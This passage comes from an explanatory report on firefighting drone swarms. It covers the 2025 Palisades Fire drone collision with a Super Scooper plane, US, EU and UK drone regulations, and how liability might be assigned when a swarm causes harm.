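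OFFSET also had a real emergency of this kind. On a windy day, drones of an older type began to fall soon after launch, while the commander's display was receiving no positions. The first attempts to recall the rest came about six minutes after launch. Each drone should therefore also monitor the wind and return by itself when the wind exceeds a safe limit.

### Sharing the air over a fire

On 9 January 2025, a private drone hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting plane that collects water from lakes or the sea, during the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone*, the drone's pilot launched it from the top of a car park to look at the fire damage, flew it at least 2.5 km and lost sight of it. The collision made a hole of about 8 by 15 cm in the left wing of the plane, which had two crew members on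 board.

A collision with a drone over the Palisades wildfire in California grounded a Super Scooper firefighting plane for five days, according to Firehouse's *Pilot of Drone that Hit 'Super Scooper' over Palisades, CA, Wildfire* (2025). A Super Scooper carries about 6,000 litres, the combined load of 300 of the 20-litre drones that Ausonio and colleagues imagined. A swarm that keeps one such plane away from a fire could easily do more harm than good.

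The collision happened even though the FAA had already banned drones from the area. KESQ's *Man who crashed drone into Super Scooper during Palisades Fire* (2025) reports that a judge later sentenced the pilot to 14 days in prison and 30 days of home detention, and ordered him to pay about $156,000. Other pilots kept flying, and the Forest Service's *Busy airspace* describes a team that detected and intercepted drones 49 times in one day at the Eaton and Palisades fires.

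An official swarm would share the air with such intruders. Al-Husseini and colleagues recommend a separate avoidance system for each drone. That system would also have to detect any private drones that don't broadcast their position. The team that looks for intruders also needs a list of the swarm's drones, because otherwise it could miss one illegal flight among 100 legitimate signals.

One person should control access to the airspace for both the drones and the crewed aircraft. Before a plane drops water, that person could order the swarm out of the plane's path and wait for confirmation that every drone has left. If one drone doesn't confirm, the plane should stay away until someone finds the drone or enough time has passed for its battery to run out.

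### What the rules allow

In the United States, most small civilian drones fly under eCFR's *Part 107* (2016), which bars one person from controlling more than one drone at a time, though the FAA can grant a waiver. Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* explains that swarm flights normally use this waiver. The FAA has also written an example application for four drones, which Rupprecht Law's *Sample 107.35 Waiver Application* reproduces with a warning that it covers only the hazards of that scenario.

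Part 107 permits dropping material unless it creates an "undue hazard to persons or property" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017), but it doesn't allow hazardous cargo. It covers only drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kg) at take-off. A drone carrying 20 litres of water would have about 5 kg left for its frame, motors and battery, so most useful water carriers need a different approval.

The pilot or an observer must also keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* calls this a significant limitation in disasters that stretch over dozens of miles. In August 2025, the FAA proposed new rules, Part 108, to make flights beyond visual line of sight routine. According to Harrison (2026), *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, the agency sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 but did not make the text public. AVweb's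 *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives the legal deadline as 7 December 2026. Until the new rules take effect, operators still need a waiver to fly beyond visual line of sight.

The proposal may not suit fires well. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* explains that drones must take off from access-controlled places with FAA-approved boundaries. A fire service launching from a roadside beside a moving fire might struggle to comply.

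Part 107 requires drones to yield to all other aircraft. The proposal would also change this by giving drones priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, with exceptions such as aircraft near airports and heliports, according to Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*. Over a fire, a helicopter with a broken transmitter could then lose priority just when drones have the most difficulty detecting it. Fire services should require their drones to give way in every case.

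The European Union sorts drone flights by risk under Regulation 2019/947. Flights in the lowest-risk category, "open", need no advance permission, but the drones must weigh less than 25 kg, stay in sight and drop nothing. A swarm that drops water therefore normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment, and that assessment must cover how one pilot controls several drones. However, EU aviation law excludes firefighting flights by or on behalf of public authorities, so national rules may apply instead.

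The United Kingdom kept the same regulation when it left the EU, including the ban on dropping material in the open category. Its Civil Aviation Authority decides whether to authorise riskier flights. The UK and the EU now amend their versions separately, so a flight approved in one may not meet the other's rules.

### Who answers for the harm?

In the Palisades collision, one pilot made one reckless decision. Responsibility is harder to assign if smoke hides a fire from a swarm, all the drones leave and the fire burns down a house. Each drone would have followed its rules, and no single drone could have stopped the fire by staying behind.

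FAA guidance that Rupprecht Law quotes makes the remote pilot "directly responsible", like the pilot of a crewed aircraft. This gives one person a clear reason to cancel a dangerous flight. But a pilot who supervises 100 drones using position data that is half a minute old may have no chance to prevent harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled.

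The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn can create a responsibility gap, because it is unfair to blame anyone for what a machine does if nobody can predict it. His argument is weaker for most of the swarms described so far. Their designers can simulate jams, delays and shared sensor failures, so unexpected behaviour may only mean that nobody tested for it. Somebody also chose the number of drones and approved the launch.

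Another approach is to make organisations pay without asking which individual was at fault. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software. Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must show that a product was defective. That could be difficult if every drone met its specification and the harm came from combining drones from two manufacturers.

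The owner of the burnt house should be compensated without having to work out which of 100 drones or six software suppliers caused the loss. The fire service chose to use the swarm, so it should pay the owner first and then recover money from a supplier whose product was at fault.

Blame should depend on what each party could have foreseen and prevented. A vendor that tested 20 drones and sold the swarm as safe with 45 is to blame if the larger group fails in a way testing would have revealed. If the service added the extra drones against the vendor's advice, the service is at fault. A commander is also at fault for ignoring a clear warning, but not if the display showed nothing wrong. Investigators need the drones' logs, the commands and a recording of the commander's display to tell these cases apart.
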